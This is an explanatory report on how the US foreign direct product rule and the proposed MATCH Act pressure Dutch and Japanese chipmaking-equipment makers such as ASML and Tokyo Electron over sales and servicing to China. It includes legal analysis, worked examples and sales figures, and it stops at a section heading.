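# Pressure on allies, the foreign direct product rule and chipmaking equipment exports to China

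## The machines, the companies and the gap between American and allied controls

Under the foreign direct product rule, part of American export law, the United States claims authority over goods made in other countries with the help of American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, administers the rule. Since 2022 Washington has used the rule, and more often the prospect of using it, to press the Dutch and Japanese governments over chipmaking equipment, the machines, parts and software that factories use to turn silicon wafers into semiconductors. Dutch and Japanese companies sell a great deal of this equipment to China, and some of it does work that no American machine can do.

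In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions, after which BIS could extend American jurisdiction to their companies' machines, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary by the Dutch technology site IO+ of reporting in the financial daily *Het Financieele Dagblad*. The bill was not yet law in the second week of December. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it, and a vote could come within days, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). A day earlier, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had raised the possibility of a delay into the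 new year.

### How a factory builds a chip, and who supplies it

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon wafer, and a chip factory (a "fab") builds each layer by repeating much the same cycle. It deposits a film, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, projects a pattern onto the resist and develops it. It then etches away the material that the resist leaves bare, sometimes fires ions into the silicon to adjust its electrical behaviour, and strips off the remaining resist. The fab also cleans and inspects the wafer between steps. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

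A handful of companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of the equipment. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography, the projection step, with Nikon and Canon of Japan far behind. Tokyo Electron, the biggest Japanese toolmaker, dominates the market for machines that coat and develop the resist, and it leads in etching along with Lam Research of California. Applied Materials, also Californian, is the largest company in deposition. Lam and Tokyo Electron compete with it there, and the Dutch company ASM International specialises in depositing films one atomic layer at a time. Screen Holdings of Japan is strongest in cleaning, and KLA of California is strongest in inspection and measurement.

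Because these companies are spread across different countries, a control imposed by one government tends to leave gaps. If Washington forbids Lam to sell an etching machine to a Chinese fab, the fab can ask Tokyo Electron for one, which the industry calls backfilling. In lithography, the United States has no large company of its own to restrict. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a spring 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the MATCH Act's stated goal is to close such gaps, which also put American producers at a disadvantage.

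### EUV, immersion DUV and repeated exposure

The machine at the centre of the dispute is the immersion DUV scanner, which prints chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Its more advanced relative is the EUV scanner, which uses extreme ultraviolet light and which only ASML makes. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that either can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

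Here CD is the width of the feature, λ the wavelength of the light, NA the numerical aperture (how widely the optics gather and focus light) and k₁ a factor for the quality of the process. An immersion DUV scanner uses light of 193 nanometres, and the water raises its numerical aperture to 1.35. An EUV scanner uses light of 13.5 nanometres and has a numerical aperture of 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest models. With k₁ at 0.3, a demanding but workable value, the formula gives a feature width of about 43 nanometres for the immersion scanner, 12 for the ordinary EUV scanner and 7 for the newest.

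The 43-nanometre limit applies to a single exposure, so a fab can make denser patterns by using several. It can split a pattern in two, print and etch every other line, coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps. Some patterns can be split across three or four exposures. Each pass needs its own mask and another round of coating, etching, cleaning and measurement, and must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres, so costs rise and more chips fail. ASML markets its EUV scanners as able to print in one exposure what otherwise takes several. A fab without EUV needs more etching and deposition per wafer, so it depends more on American and Japanese suppliers as well as on ASML.

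Chinese fabs took this route after 2019, when The Hague, under American pressure, blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China. IO+ reported that they bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running in China. Huawei can use repeated exposures on such machines to produce its Ascend chips, which are central to Chinese work on artificial intelligence. The 300 figure probably covers only immersion machines, since ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all kinds worldwide in 2024. If so, the Chinese stock equals more than two years of ASML's immersion output at its 2026 capacity, which ASML (2026) put at around 130 machines when it released its second-quarter results.

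### Why Washington ties the machines to AI and military power

In October 2022, BIS introduced its first broad controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them. It argued that China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve military planning, logistics and autonomous systems. AI has since become the most prominent part of the argument for controls. IO+ quotes FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, as calling DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

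There is a practical case for that view. Chips are small and easy to divert. An indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 alleges that a group of businessmen conspired to divert servers full of Nvidia's AI chips to China, ABC News reported. A scanner is enormous, comes from one of very few factories and needs its maker's engineers for years. But immersion DUV scanners also serve ordinary industry, and no feature of the machine ties it to one use. DUV machines print most of the layers in microchips, including those in cars and household electronics. China's two main memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, also rely heavily on ASML, according to CSIS, and memory is both a consumer product and a scarce component of AI data centres.

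### The vocabulary of export control

A licence is a government's permission for a particular export. If a machine needs a licence, officials decide whether it can be exported, and they may approve every application or none. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve.

Governments can require a licence to export an item to anyone in a country, which is a countrywide control, or only to named organisations or factories, which is an end-user control. The best-known American end-user control is the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. End-user controls spare harmless buyers, but they depend on officials knowing who really uses a machine, and a company can set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS can list it. To address this, the Commerce Department extended the list in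 October 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China. Countrywide controls don't require officials to identify the user, but they also restrict fabs that make chips for products such as washing machines.

All the American measures are part of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own control lists and licensing offices.

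### Where the three countries differ

The table gives the month each government introduced a measure. Where the evidence describes a practice instead, the table gives the date of that description. "Servicing" means installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and technical help for machines already sold.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Licence required (ASML, 2025 report); no American maker | First sale to China blocked in 2019; licence required (ASML, 2025 report) | No Japanese maker |
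| Immersion DUV scanners | Licence for China above a set accuracy, October 2023; no American maker | Licence for advanced models, September 2023; older models added, September 2024; EU-wide, November 2025 | Licence for advanced models, July 2023 |
| Etching, deposition, cleaning | Licence for specified tools, October 2022; many more types, December 2024 | Licence for certain deposition tools, September 2023 | Part of a list of 23 types of equipment, July 2023 |
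| Inspection and measurement | Specified tools, widened December 2024 | Certain systems, January 2025 | Narrow coverage in the July 2023 list |
| Named factories | Licence for any item under US export law going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, October 2022; 140 additions to the Entity List, December 2024 | No public counterpart; discreet limits on supplying advanced fabs (CSIS, spring 2026) | End-user list aimed at weapons programmes; discreet limits on supplying advanced fabs (CSIS, spring 2026) |
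| Parts and servicing | Parts under US export law fall within the factory control above; limits on Americans' support for advanced fabs, October 2022 | Spare parts, updates and maintenance still reach machines in China (IO+, October 2026) | No general ban; discreet limits on serving advanced fabs (CSIS, spring 2026) |

The three lists overlap more in the types of machine they cover than the public argument suggests. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News says the Dutch limits cover ASML's most cutting-edge machines and the MATCH Act is aimed at older ones. That is a fair description of sales but not of the licensing rules, because ASML already needs a Dutch licence for its immersion DUV scanners. Yet Heise's *Lithography systems*, a German report on the company's results for the third quarter of 2025, still presented one immersion model, the Twinscan NXT:1980Di, as a machine that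 ASML may sell to China. Much of the gap therefore lies in how officials decide licence applications. The Dutch and Japanese governments say little in public about those decisions, so outsiders have to infer them from sales.

The gap is clearer for factories and servicing. Once BIS considers a Chinese fab advanced, an American supplier needs a licence to send it even a valve. ASML can still service scanners it has already delivered, though its American staff face limits on what they may do for advanced fabs. The company has around 10,000 customer-support employees, and service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. About 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past thirty years are still in use. A ban on new sales alone would leave the scanners now in China productive for a long time, which is why the bill's sponsors targeted servicing too.

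### What the toolmakers earn in China

Customers in China provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, down from 36.1 per cent of €28.3 billion in 2024, or about €10.2 billion. (CSIS gives 27 per cent for 2025, but ASML's own figure is better.) The company expects a share of about 20 per cent in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

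China's share of ASML's business is shrinking mainly because demand for AI chips has increased sales elsewhere, while revenue from China has barely changed. In July ASML forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026, and the third quarter alone brought a record €11.7 billion, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). A fifth of the July forecast is €8.6 billion to €9 billion. Servicing accounts for a modest part of the revenue from China, usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year.

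The other large toolmakers depend on China at least as much. Tokyo Electron took about two-fifths of its revenue there in the financial year to March 2025. According to their annual reports for financial 2025, the share was about 30 per cent at Applied Materials and about a third at both Lam Research and KLA. The three American companies' sales to China totalled about $19 billion, well above ASML's figure. The comparison is rough because the financial years end in different months, but it weakens the claim that American companies are shut out of a market open to their allied competitors. American controls severely restrict sales to advanced fabs but still allow a great deal of trade with the rest of Chinese industry.

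### Three meanings of "effective"

People who argue over whether the foreign direct product rule is effective often mean different things by "effective". A lawyer may mean that the rule covers a sale, so a Dutch company that ships a given scanner to Shanghai without an American licence has broken American law. Whether the rule covers the sale depends on how the machine was made and what is inside it.

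A diplomat is more likely to mean that the company obeys. ASML or Tokyo Electron would stop selling and servicing machines even though its own government had not told it to and China might punish it for stopping. Under decrees that Beijing adopted in 2026, IO+ reported, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions.

The sponsors of the MATCH Act want to hold back Chinese chipmaking, and the bill could fail to do that even if the companies comply. Chinese engineers might keep their scanners running without ASML, or take them apart and copy them, as the bill's critics expect. A company that cannot do without its American parts, staff and customers may comply with a rule even if it is doubtful that the rule legally covers its machines.

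## How the foreign direct product rule reaches a machine built abroad

American export law applies to goods inside the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. A scanner that ASML assembles in the Netherlands is neither, so BIS needs some other connection before it can require a licence to send one to China. The Export Administration Regulations provide two such connections. Under the de minimis test, American law covers a foreign machine if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. Under the foreign direct product rule, American law covers the machine regardless of that share if its maker used American technology to build it, or if it contains a chip that someone else made with American technology.

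The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written a series of product rules, each for particular goods going to particular places or buyers. The two that matter most for chipmaking equipment come from its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The equipment rule covers the most advanced machines going anywhere in China. The Footnote 5 rule covers a longer list of machines going to certain Chinese chipmakers, which BIS marks with footnote 5 on the Entity List. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) changed both rules somewhat six weeks later.

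Either rule applies only if the machine has a link to American technology and is on the rule's list of equipment. The seller must also know, or have reason to know, that the machine is going to a covered place or buyer. Even then, the seller may not need a licence, because BIS exempts most sellers in 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

### The link to American technology

*US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the two branches of the general test. American law covers a foreign item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also covers one that comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself a direct product of such technology. "Technology" here means information, such as designs and process recipes. A direct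 product is the immediate result of using that information, and a major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment.

Neither branch fits a European scanner very well. A company that designs its own machine can argue that the machine is not the direct product of American designs. When BIS assesses the plant, it counts only equipment derived from listed kinds of American technology, nearly all of which concern chipmaking equipment. A chip fab is full of such equipment, but a hall where technicians assemble scanners may have very little.

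In December 2024 BIS therefore added a third possibility, that the machine contains something made by a plant of this kind, which in practice means a chip. Suppose a Californian company designs an etching machine, a Taiwanese fab uses it to make a controller chip, and a Dutch company fits the chip into a scanner. That is enough to link the scanner to American technology, even if the scanner contains no American part and no American worked on it. BIS counts packaging and testing as part of producing a chip, so using American equipment only to test the chip would also be enough.

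Few toolmakers could trace every chip in a machine back to the equipment that produced it. BIS deals with this through a "red flag", a warning that a seller must resolve before going ahead with a sale. If a machine is on the relevant list and contains at least one chip, BIS treats that as a red flag that the machine has the necessary link to American technology. It presumes that any chip depended on at least one American tool, or foreign tool derived from American technology, because such tools are so common in chip factories. Since every modern scanner or etching machine contains chips, a listed machine in effect meets the first test unless the seller can show otherwise.

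### Which machines and which buyers

The equipment rule and the Footnote 5 rule use different lists. For lithography, BIS first applies the Rayleigh criterion with the process factor k₁ fixed at 0.25, and the result must be 45 nanometres or less. The result for an immersion DUV scanner is about 36 nanometres. Older "dry" scanners work in air and cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so with the same light their result is at least 48 nanometres and only immersion scanners meet this test.

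BIS then divides the immersion scanners by overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one already printed. Scanners with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less are on the stricter list, and the equipment rule applies to them. Those with an error of more than 1.5 but no more than 2.4 nanometres are on the looser list, and only the Footnote 5 rule applies to them. ASML's Twinscan NXT:1980Di is on the looser list.

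Until December 2024, both groups of scanners were in the same entry of the American control list. BIS then moved the less accurate ones out, explaining that they have legitimate uses in making ordinary chips and do not warrant a countrywide licence requirement or a presumption of denial. That reasoning is in tension with the case for the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of immersion scanners more broadly.

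The lists for other equipment work in a similar way. One type of etching machine is on the stricter list if its gas valves switch in under 300 milliseconds and the plate that holds the wafer has at least 20 separately heated zones. It is on the looser list if the valves take up to 500 milliseconds or the plate has as few as 10 zones. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), another law firm's summary, counts 24 types of equipment that BIS newly controlled in December 2024. The lists also include specially designed parts and some upgrade kits, such as one that lets a listed scanner process over 1 per cent more wafers an hour.

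The equipment rule applies when the machine is going to Macau or to a country in BIS's Country Group D:5, whoever the buyer is. Group D:5 covers the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Footnote 5 rule depends on the buyer. In December 2024 BIS gave the footnote to 16 companies and other organisations, nine of them new to the Entity List and seven already on it. The rule applies if one of them is a party to the sale, or if the machine will go into equipment that one of them has made or ordered. An advanced factory without the footnote could still buy the machine. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to any factory in China that makes advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, the main working memory in computers, whether or not the factory is on the Entity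 List. For logic chips, "advanced" means the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or any chip with non-planar transistors. The extension does not cover factories that make only flash memory, such as YMTC's.

Both rules apply to commodities, which under American export law exclude software and technology. They can cover a replacement lens or a circuit board, but not repairs by a Dutch engineer to a scanner in Shanghai or a software update that ASML writes in the Netherlands, unless some other American control applies. This is a serious gap for a ban on servicing, and one reason the MATCH Act's sponsors want wider definitions.

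### Counting American parts by value

The de minimis test is simpler. The seller divides the total value of the controlled American parts by the price of the machine. Controlled parts are those that would need a licence if shipped to the destination separately. For China, the usual threshold is 25 per cent. A foreign company whose machine is close to the threshold can replace some American parts with non-American ones, a practice known as designing out.

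For machines covered by either of its new product rules, BIS also cut this threshold to zero. The zero threshold applies only if the machine contains a chip of American origin that falls under the electronics, computing or telecommunications sections of the control list. An American valve or laser without such a chip would not bring the machine under American law. The zero threshold therefore covers machines containing American chips, much as the product rules cover machines containing chips made elsewhere with American tools.

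The less accurate immersion scanners were already subject to an older zero threshold, which applies when they are going to be used for advanced logic chips. Any controlled American content, whether or not it is a chip, is enough to bring these scanners under US export rules. BIS makes an exception if the exporting country has put the scanner on its own control list, and it notes in a footnote to the regulation that Japan and the Netherlands have both done so. So even before the December 2024 rule, an ally could remove one basis for US control over its machines by controlling them itself.

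### What the exemption switches off

The rule exempts Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and every European Union member except Cyprus and Malta. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt. Before publication, press reports had disagreed about whether South Korea would be.

BIS says it exempts these countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and have the legal authority to control the key machines. South Korea is not exempt, even though it belongs to the main such arrangement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership alone cannot explain the list, and the bargaining behind it probably explains more.

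Under the equipment rule, a seller in an exempted country does not need an American licence unless it is headquartered in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The Footnote 5 rule has much the same effect, because BIS lists the situations in which a seller needs a licence, and ordinary exports from an exempted country are not among them.

The exemption removes the need for a licence, but BIS still claims that American law covers the machine. The regulation describes an exempted scanner as "an item subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). BIS could therefore require licences from ASML just by deleting the Netherlands from the list. It could do so without advance notice or public comment, because Congress has excused export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure.

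Removing a country from the exempt list would not necessarily subject its sellers to the licence requirement, because the equipment rule also exempts sellers whose country has equivalent controls. BIS treats controls as equivalent only if the country has the machine on its control list and applies the same policy as the United States when deciding on licences. The Dutch government has listed ASML's immersion scanners but appears to approve sales that Washington would refuse. If the Netherlands were removed from the 33 exempt countries, the dispute would therefore be over how Dutch officials decide licence applications.

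Even with the exemption, several American controls still apply to Dutch and Japanese companies:

- The exemption from the equipment rule depends on where the seller is located. If a Dutch company's subsidiary ships a machine on the stricter list to China from a factory in Singapore, it needs an American licence unless Singapore has equivalent controls.
- Machines and parts in the main category of the looser list, which includes the less accurate scanners, need a licence if a Dutch or Japanese company sends them to a Footnote 5 buyer from a country such as Singapore, Taiwan or Malaysia.
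- The same machines and parts need a licence if the company's Chinese subsidiary transfers them to such a buyer within China. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the fab for which the company originally exported it does not count as a transfer, but selling from general stock probably does.
- The 25 per cent threshold still applies, as do the controls on American-made spare parts and the limits on what Americans may do for advanced Chinese fabs.

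The third of these matters for servicing because a company that keeps spare parts in China for any customer who needs them may need an American licence to hand one over. In December 2024, BIS also added red flags about servicing. One is a request to maintain a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work than the original sale allowed.

### A Dutch scanner

In a hypothetical example, a Dutch company sells an immersion DUV scanner for €60 million to a Chinese fab with a Footnote 5 designation and ships it from the Netherlands. The scanner contains €6 million of controlled American parts, including at least one American chip, and its overlay error of 1.4 nanometres puts it on the stricter list.

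The American parts make up €6 million of the scanner's €60 million price, or 10 per cent. Under the 25 per cent threshold, the scanner would fall under American law only if those parts were worth more than €15 million. The other tests give different results.

| Test (invented figures) | Does American law cover the scanner? | American licence needed under this test? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent threshold | No, American content is 10 per cent | No |
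| Zero threshold, no exemption | Yes, because of the American chip | Yes |
| Equipment rule, no exemption | Yes, because of any chip made with American tools | Yes |
| Zero threshold, with exemption | No, the threshold returns to 25 per cent | No |
| Equipment rule, with exemption | Yes | No |

"No exemption" in the table refers to a case where the Netherlands is no longer among the 33 countries and BIS does not consider Dutch controls equivalent. The exemption currently applies, so the company needs a Dutch licence for this sale but no American one under these rules.

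If the company replaces all €6 million of American parts with European and Japanese ones, the zero threshold no longer applies, because the scanner contains no American chips. The equipment rule still covers the scanner unless the company can also show that no chip in it came from a fab with American-derived tools. Replacing American parts is expensive but possible, whereas removing every chip that depended on an American tool would require the company's suppliers, and their suppliers, to change how they make chips.

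If the overlay error were 2 nanometres instead, the scanner would be on the looser list and the Footnote 5 rule would apply. The company could still ship it from the Netherlands without an American licence, but would need one to ship it from a warehouse in Singapore.

### A Japanese etching tool

The second example, also with invented figures, is an etching machine that a Japanese company sells for ¥800 million, including ¥40 million of controlled American parts. The machine is on the looser list because it can etch holes that are less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, which memory makers need for DRAM. The buyer is again a Footnote 5 fab.

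The machine's American content is 5 per cent, well below the 25 per cent threshold. If one of the American parts is a chip, the zero threshold still brings the machine under American law. The Footnote 5 rule also does so if any chip in the machine came from a plant with American-derived tools. The company does not need an American licence because it is exporting from Japan, but it would need one if it exported from a factory in Malaysia.

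A South Korean competitor with the same machine needs an American licence to export it from South Korea unless its government has equivalent controls. Japanese companies would face the same requirement if BIS took Japan off the list of exempt countries. BIS considers applications case by case when a foreign machine that needs no American licence could do the same job, unless the buyer's entry on the Entity List sets a different policy. With Japan exempt, the Korean company can argue that a refusal would only hand the sale to a Japanese rival. BIS thereby acknowledges this problem, known as backfilling.

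### How strong is the legal claim?

The most practical weakness is that it is hard to prove whether a scanner contains a chip made with a relevant tool. A red flag is a warning, and BIS based this one on how common American tools are in chip factories generally, without examining the chips in any particular scanner. If a company ignored the warning and American officials took it to court, they would presumably have to trace at least one chip to a relevant tool. The company could hardly prove that no such chip existed.

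That uncertainty favours BIS as long as companies are cautious. In January 2025 BIS made clear that it can notify a company individually that its foreign-made products are subject to American law under a product rule. Such a notice does not change the tests, but a company that has received one can no longer claim it didn't know. A court is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty soon, because Congress has exempted most BIS decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

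Claiming jurisdiction over a machine because it contains a chip is harder to defend in principle. BIS says the machines contain a "critical component" that nobody could have produced without American technology. But the text of the rule does not require the component to be critical, so any chip counts, even a cheap one that controls a fan. By the same logic, the United States could claim jurisdiction over almost any car, aircraft or washing machine. BIS answers that it applies the rule only to particular combinations of machines, destinations and buyers. That does limit how it uses the claim today, but BIS set the limit and can change it.

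The broadest objection comes from international law. States generally accept that a government may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. They also accept, though with more dispute, that it may act against some foreign conduct that threatens its security or has substantial effects inside its borders. A Dutch company that sells a Dutch machine to a Chinese buyer is neither American nor on American territory. To justify controlling the sale, Washington has to treat the technology as if it remained under American jurisdiction abroad.

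European governments rejected that idea in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality and that no rule of international law allows jurisdiction to follow them abroad. That year, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the American ban. The court found no basis in international law for applying the ban to the sale. The case concerned American ownership rather than American technology, so it isn't a direct precedent for ASML, but it suggests how a Dutch court might approach the question.

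Dutch ministers have made a similar objection to the MATCH Act. According to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a Chinese state media report, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extra-jurisdictional" and his foreign minister said the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), also from Chinese state media, cites Bloomberg for the trade minister's statement to parliament opposing the bill's extraterritorial reach. These are political statements about a bill, not about the existing rule, from which Dutch companies are largely exempt.

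China's foreign ministry uses the phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" for American controls in general. It used it again in November 2026 for a new rule on AI chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But Beijing is not well placed to object on principle, because in October 2025 it announced a rule of the same type for foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths or rare-earth technology. It suspended that rule the following month.

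In reply, the United States first cites its own law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and BIS interprets the law's purpose as including control of products of American technology that others could use against American security. BIS also argues that the machines would already face restrictions if they came from the United States, and that a machine that depends on American technology should not escape those restrictions just because it was assembled abroad. American lawyers can also argue that a company accepts American conditions when it accepts American technology, and that every state may protect itself against serious threats.

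The argument from acceptance is reasonable for a company that licenses American designs or buys American tools and knows the terms. It is much weaker for one that buys a chip from a Taiwanese supplier without knowing what equipment the supplier used. The argument from security does not depend on the use of American technology. If Chinese chipmaking is a serious enough threat to justify American jurisdiction over a Dutch scanner, it would do so whether or not the scanner contained a chip made with American tools. An American court would probably not dwell on either difficulty, because it would apply the statute and the regulations as American law, which a Dutch court would have no duty to do.

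## What threats and exemptions have obtained since 2022

BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the equipment rule on the day it issued the rule, so no Dutch or Japanese toolmaker has had to decide whether to obey it for a machine shipped from its home country. The evidence about what the rule can achieve comes from four years of bargaining. Washington first asked the two governments to stop sales of advanced lithography machines to China and to prevent backfilling. In 2024 it also asked them to stop their companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs. The two governments did much of what Washington first asked, but ASML still services scanners in China.

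### October 2022: American controls without allied agreement

BIS consulted allied governments before it issued its controls on 7 October 2022, but did not wait for them to agree. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written a few months later, calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". In the short term, the United States could seriously damage Chinese chipmaking on its own, because the rules covered 11 types of advanced equipment that no foreign company could replace.

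The longer-term risk was that Dutch and Japanese companies might start competing with American ones in these fields. They had mostly avoided doing so because the research would have cost billions for a small share of the market, but it might have paid off if American companies left China. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

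Going first also had advantages. Chinese companies were already buying equipment in anticipation of controls, and a long negotiation would have given them more time. The Biden administration also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to make sacrifices it refused to make itself. Three weeks after the rules came out, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said allies knew "we're expecting them to cover likewise", according to TechNode's *US urges allies to join chip curbs against China* (2022). By then Japan had begun closed-door talks about the request.

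The US government made no public threat to extend its export controls to chipmaking machines made in allied countries. The October 2022 rules included foreign direct product rules for advanced chips and supercomputers, but none for chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese officials could see that BIS might write one, which may have influenced them.

### The January 2023 understanding and the controls that followed

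Fortune (2023) reported that over the previous six months Washington had gone beyond EUV and demanded that ASML stop sending China some of its DUV equipment. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an agreement in late January 2023 but published nothing. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they had not yet worked out all the details. CSIS's sources confirmed that, as part of the agreement, the Dutch and Japanese governments would restrict advanced lithography machines and stop their companies from backfilling American sales.

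The governments kept quiet to give China less reason to retaliate. CSIS noted that the Dutch government might never publish some changes, such as moving from case-by-case licence decisions to a presumption of denial. Secrecy probably made it easier for the allies to agree, but because of it outsiders cannot compare what the allies promised with what they did.

Japan announced its controls in March 2023 and brought them into force in July. They require a licence to export 23 types of equipment anywhere except a few dozen friendly countries, and do not name China. Some Japanese officials and business leaders worried that following the United States would provoke China and hurt companies with many Chinese customers, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. The Dutch government outlined its controls in March too. From September, exporters needed a licence for advanced immersion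 scanners and certain deposition tools, though ASML already had licences to ship some of those scanners until the end of the year.

Washington obtained more in this round than in any later one, while applying the least public pressure. The Dutch and Japanese governments had their own reasons to act. The Dutch government told parliament that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022 had described China as the country's greatest strategic challenge. The United States had already accepted heavy losses for its own companies, which made its request harder to dismiss as commercially motivated.

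### October 2023: an American licence for a Dutch scanner

BIS tightened its controls in October 2023, again without waiting for its allies. Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official, said the agency preferred to act with them but would "not hesitate to act unilaterally", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023).

The update introduced the older zero threshold for less accurate immersion scanners, so ASML needed an American licence to ship an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands to an advanced Chinese logic fab. BIS claimed jurisdiction based on the American parts inside the scanner, although the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips has described the requirement as a use of the foreign direct product rule.

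In September 2024 the Dutch government put these scanners on its own control list, which ended the zero threshold for them. Van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, describes the Dutch government as copying the American restriction, but it also regained the power to decide on each sale. In this case the United States did apply its law to complete Dutch machines, and the Dutch government responded with its own control within a year. However, the American measure was narrow, and other Chinese fabs could still buy the same scanner.

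### Sales to China before and after the controls

American officials foresaw that Chinese fabs would stock up while the Dutch government prepared its controls. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the American and Dutch governments secretly agreed in 2023 to limit ASML's deliveries to China until the new restrictions took full effect in January 2024. ASML was supposed to prioritize customers outside China when shipping immersion scanners. But demand from those customers was weak, so ASML turned to Chinese buyers, and the Dutch government allowed more shipments.

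According to ASML's quarterly results, China accounted for 8 per cent of its sales of new machines in the first quarter of 2023, 24 per cent in the second, 46 per cent in the third, when the Dutch controls came into force, and 39 per cent in the fourth.

The annual figures in the table come from ASML's reports and from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained data from the five largest toolmakers.

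| ASML's business in China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, including servicing | €2.9 billion | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion |
| Share of ASML's total sales | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Share of immersion DUV scanners sold | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Share of dry scanners sold | 36% | 52% | 64% |

ASML sold about 80 immersion scanners worldwide in 2022 and between 125 and 130 in each of the next two years. The shares in the table therefore correspond to roughly 20, 55 and 90 machines for China, or about 165 over the three years.

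The controls stopped sales of the models they covered. According to the committee, Chinese orders for the advanced NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the less accurate NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Chinese fabs can use the older model to make 7-nanometre chips, though apparently with much lower efficiency and more defects.

Stockpiling explains only part of the increase. China's share of dry scanners also rose steeply, although the new controls did not cover them. ASML said it was working through old orders, because in earlier years it could deliver less than half of what its Chinese customers wanted. After the January 2024 deadline, China still accounted for between 47 and 49 per cent of new-machine sales in each of the next three quarters, so buyers were not simply rushing to beat that deadline. Many were probably preparing for the next round of controls, and others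 were expanding their production of ordinary chips.

China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue also rose, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than two-fifths the following year and almost half between April and June 2024. The five largest toolmakers' combined sales to China reached $38 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The three American companies among them also sold more there, so lenient allied controls cannot explain the whole increase.

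China's share of ASML's machine sales did not fall sharply until the first quarter of 2026, when it dropped to 19 per cent from 36 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026). ASML's chief executive had already predicted a significant decline in Chinese demand when the company released its results for the third quarter of 2025, Energy Daily reported. By then, Chinese fabs had bought far more immersion scanners than in earlier years, which reduced the effect of any later ban on sales and made servicing a more important target for restrictions.

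### The 2024 threat and the exemption

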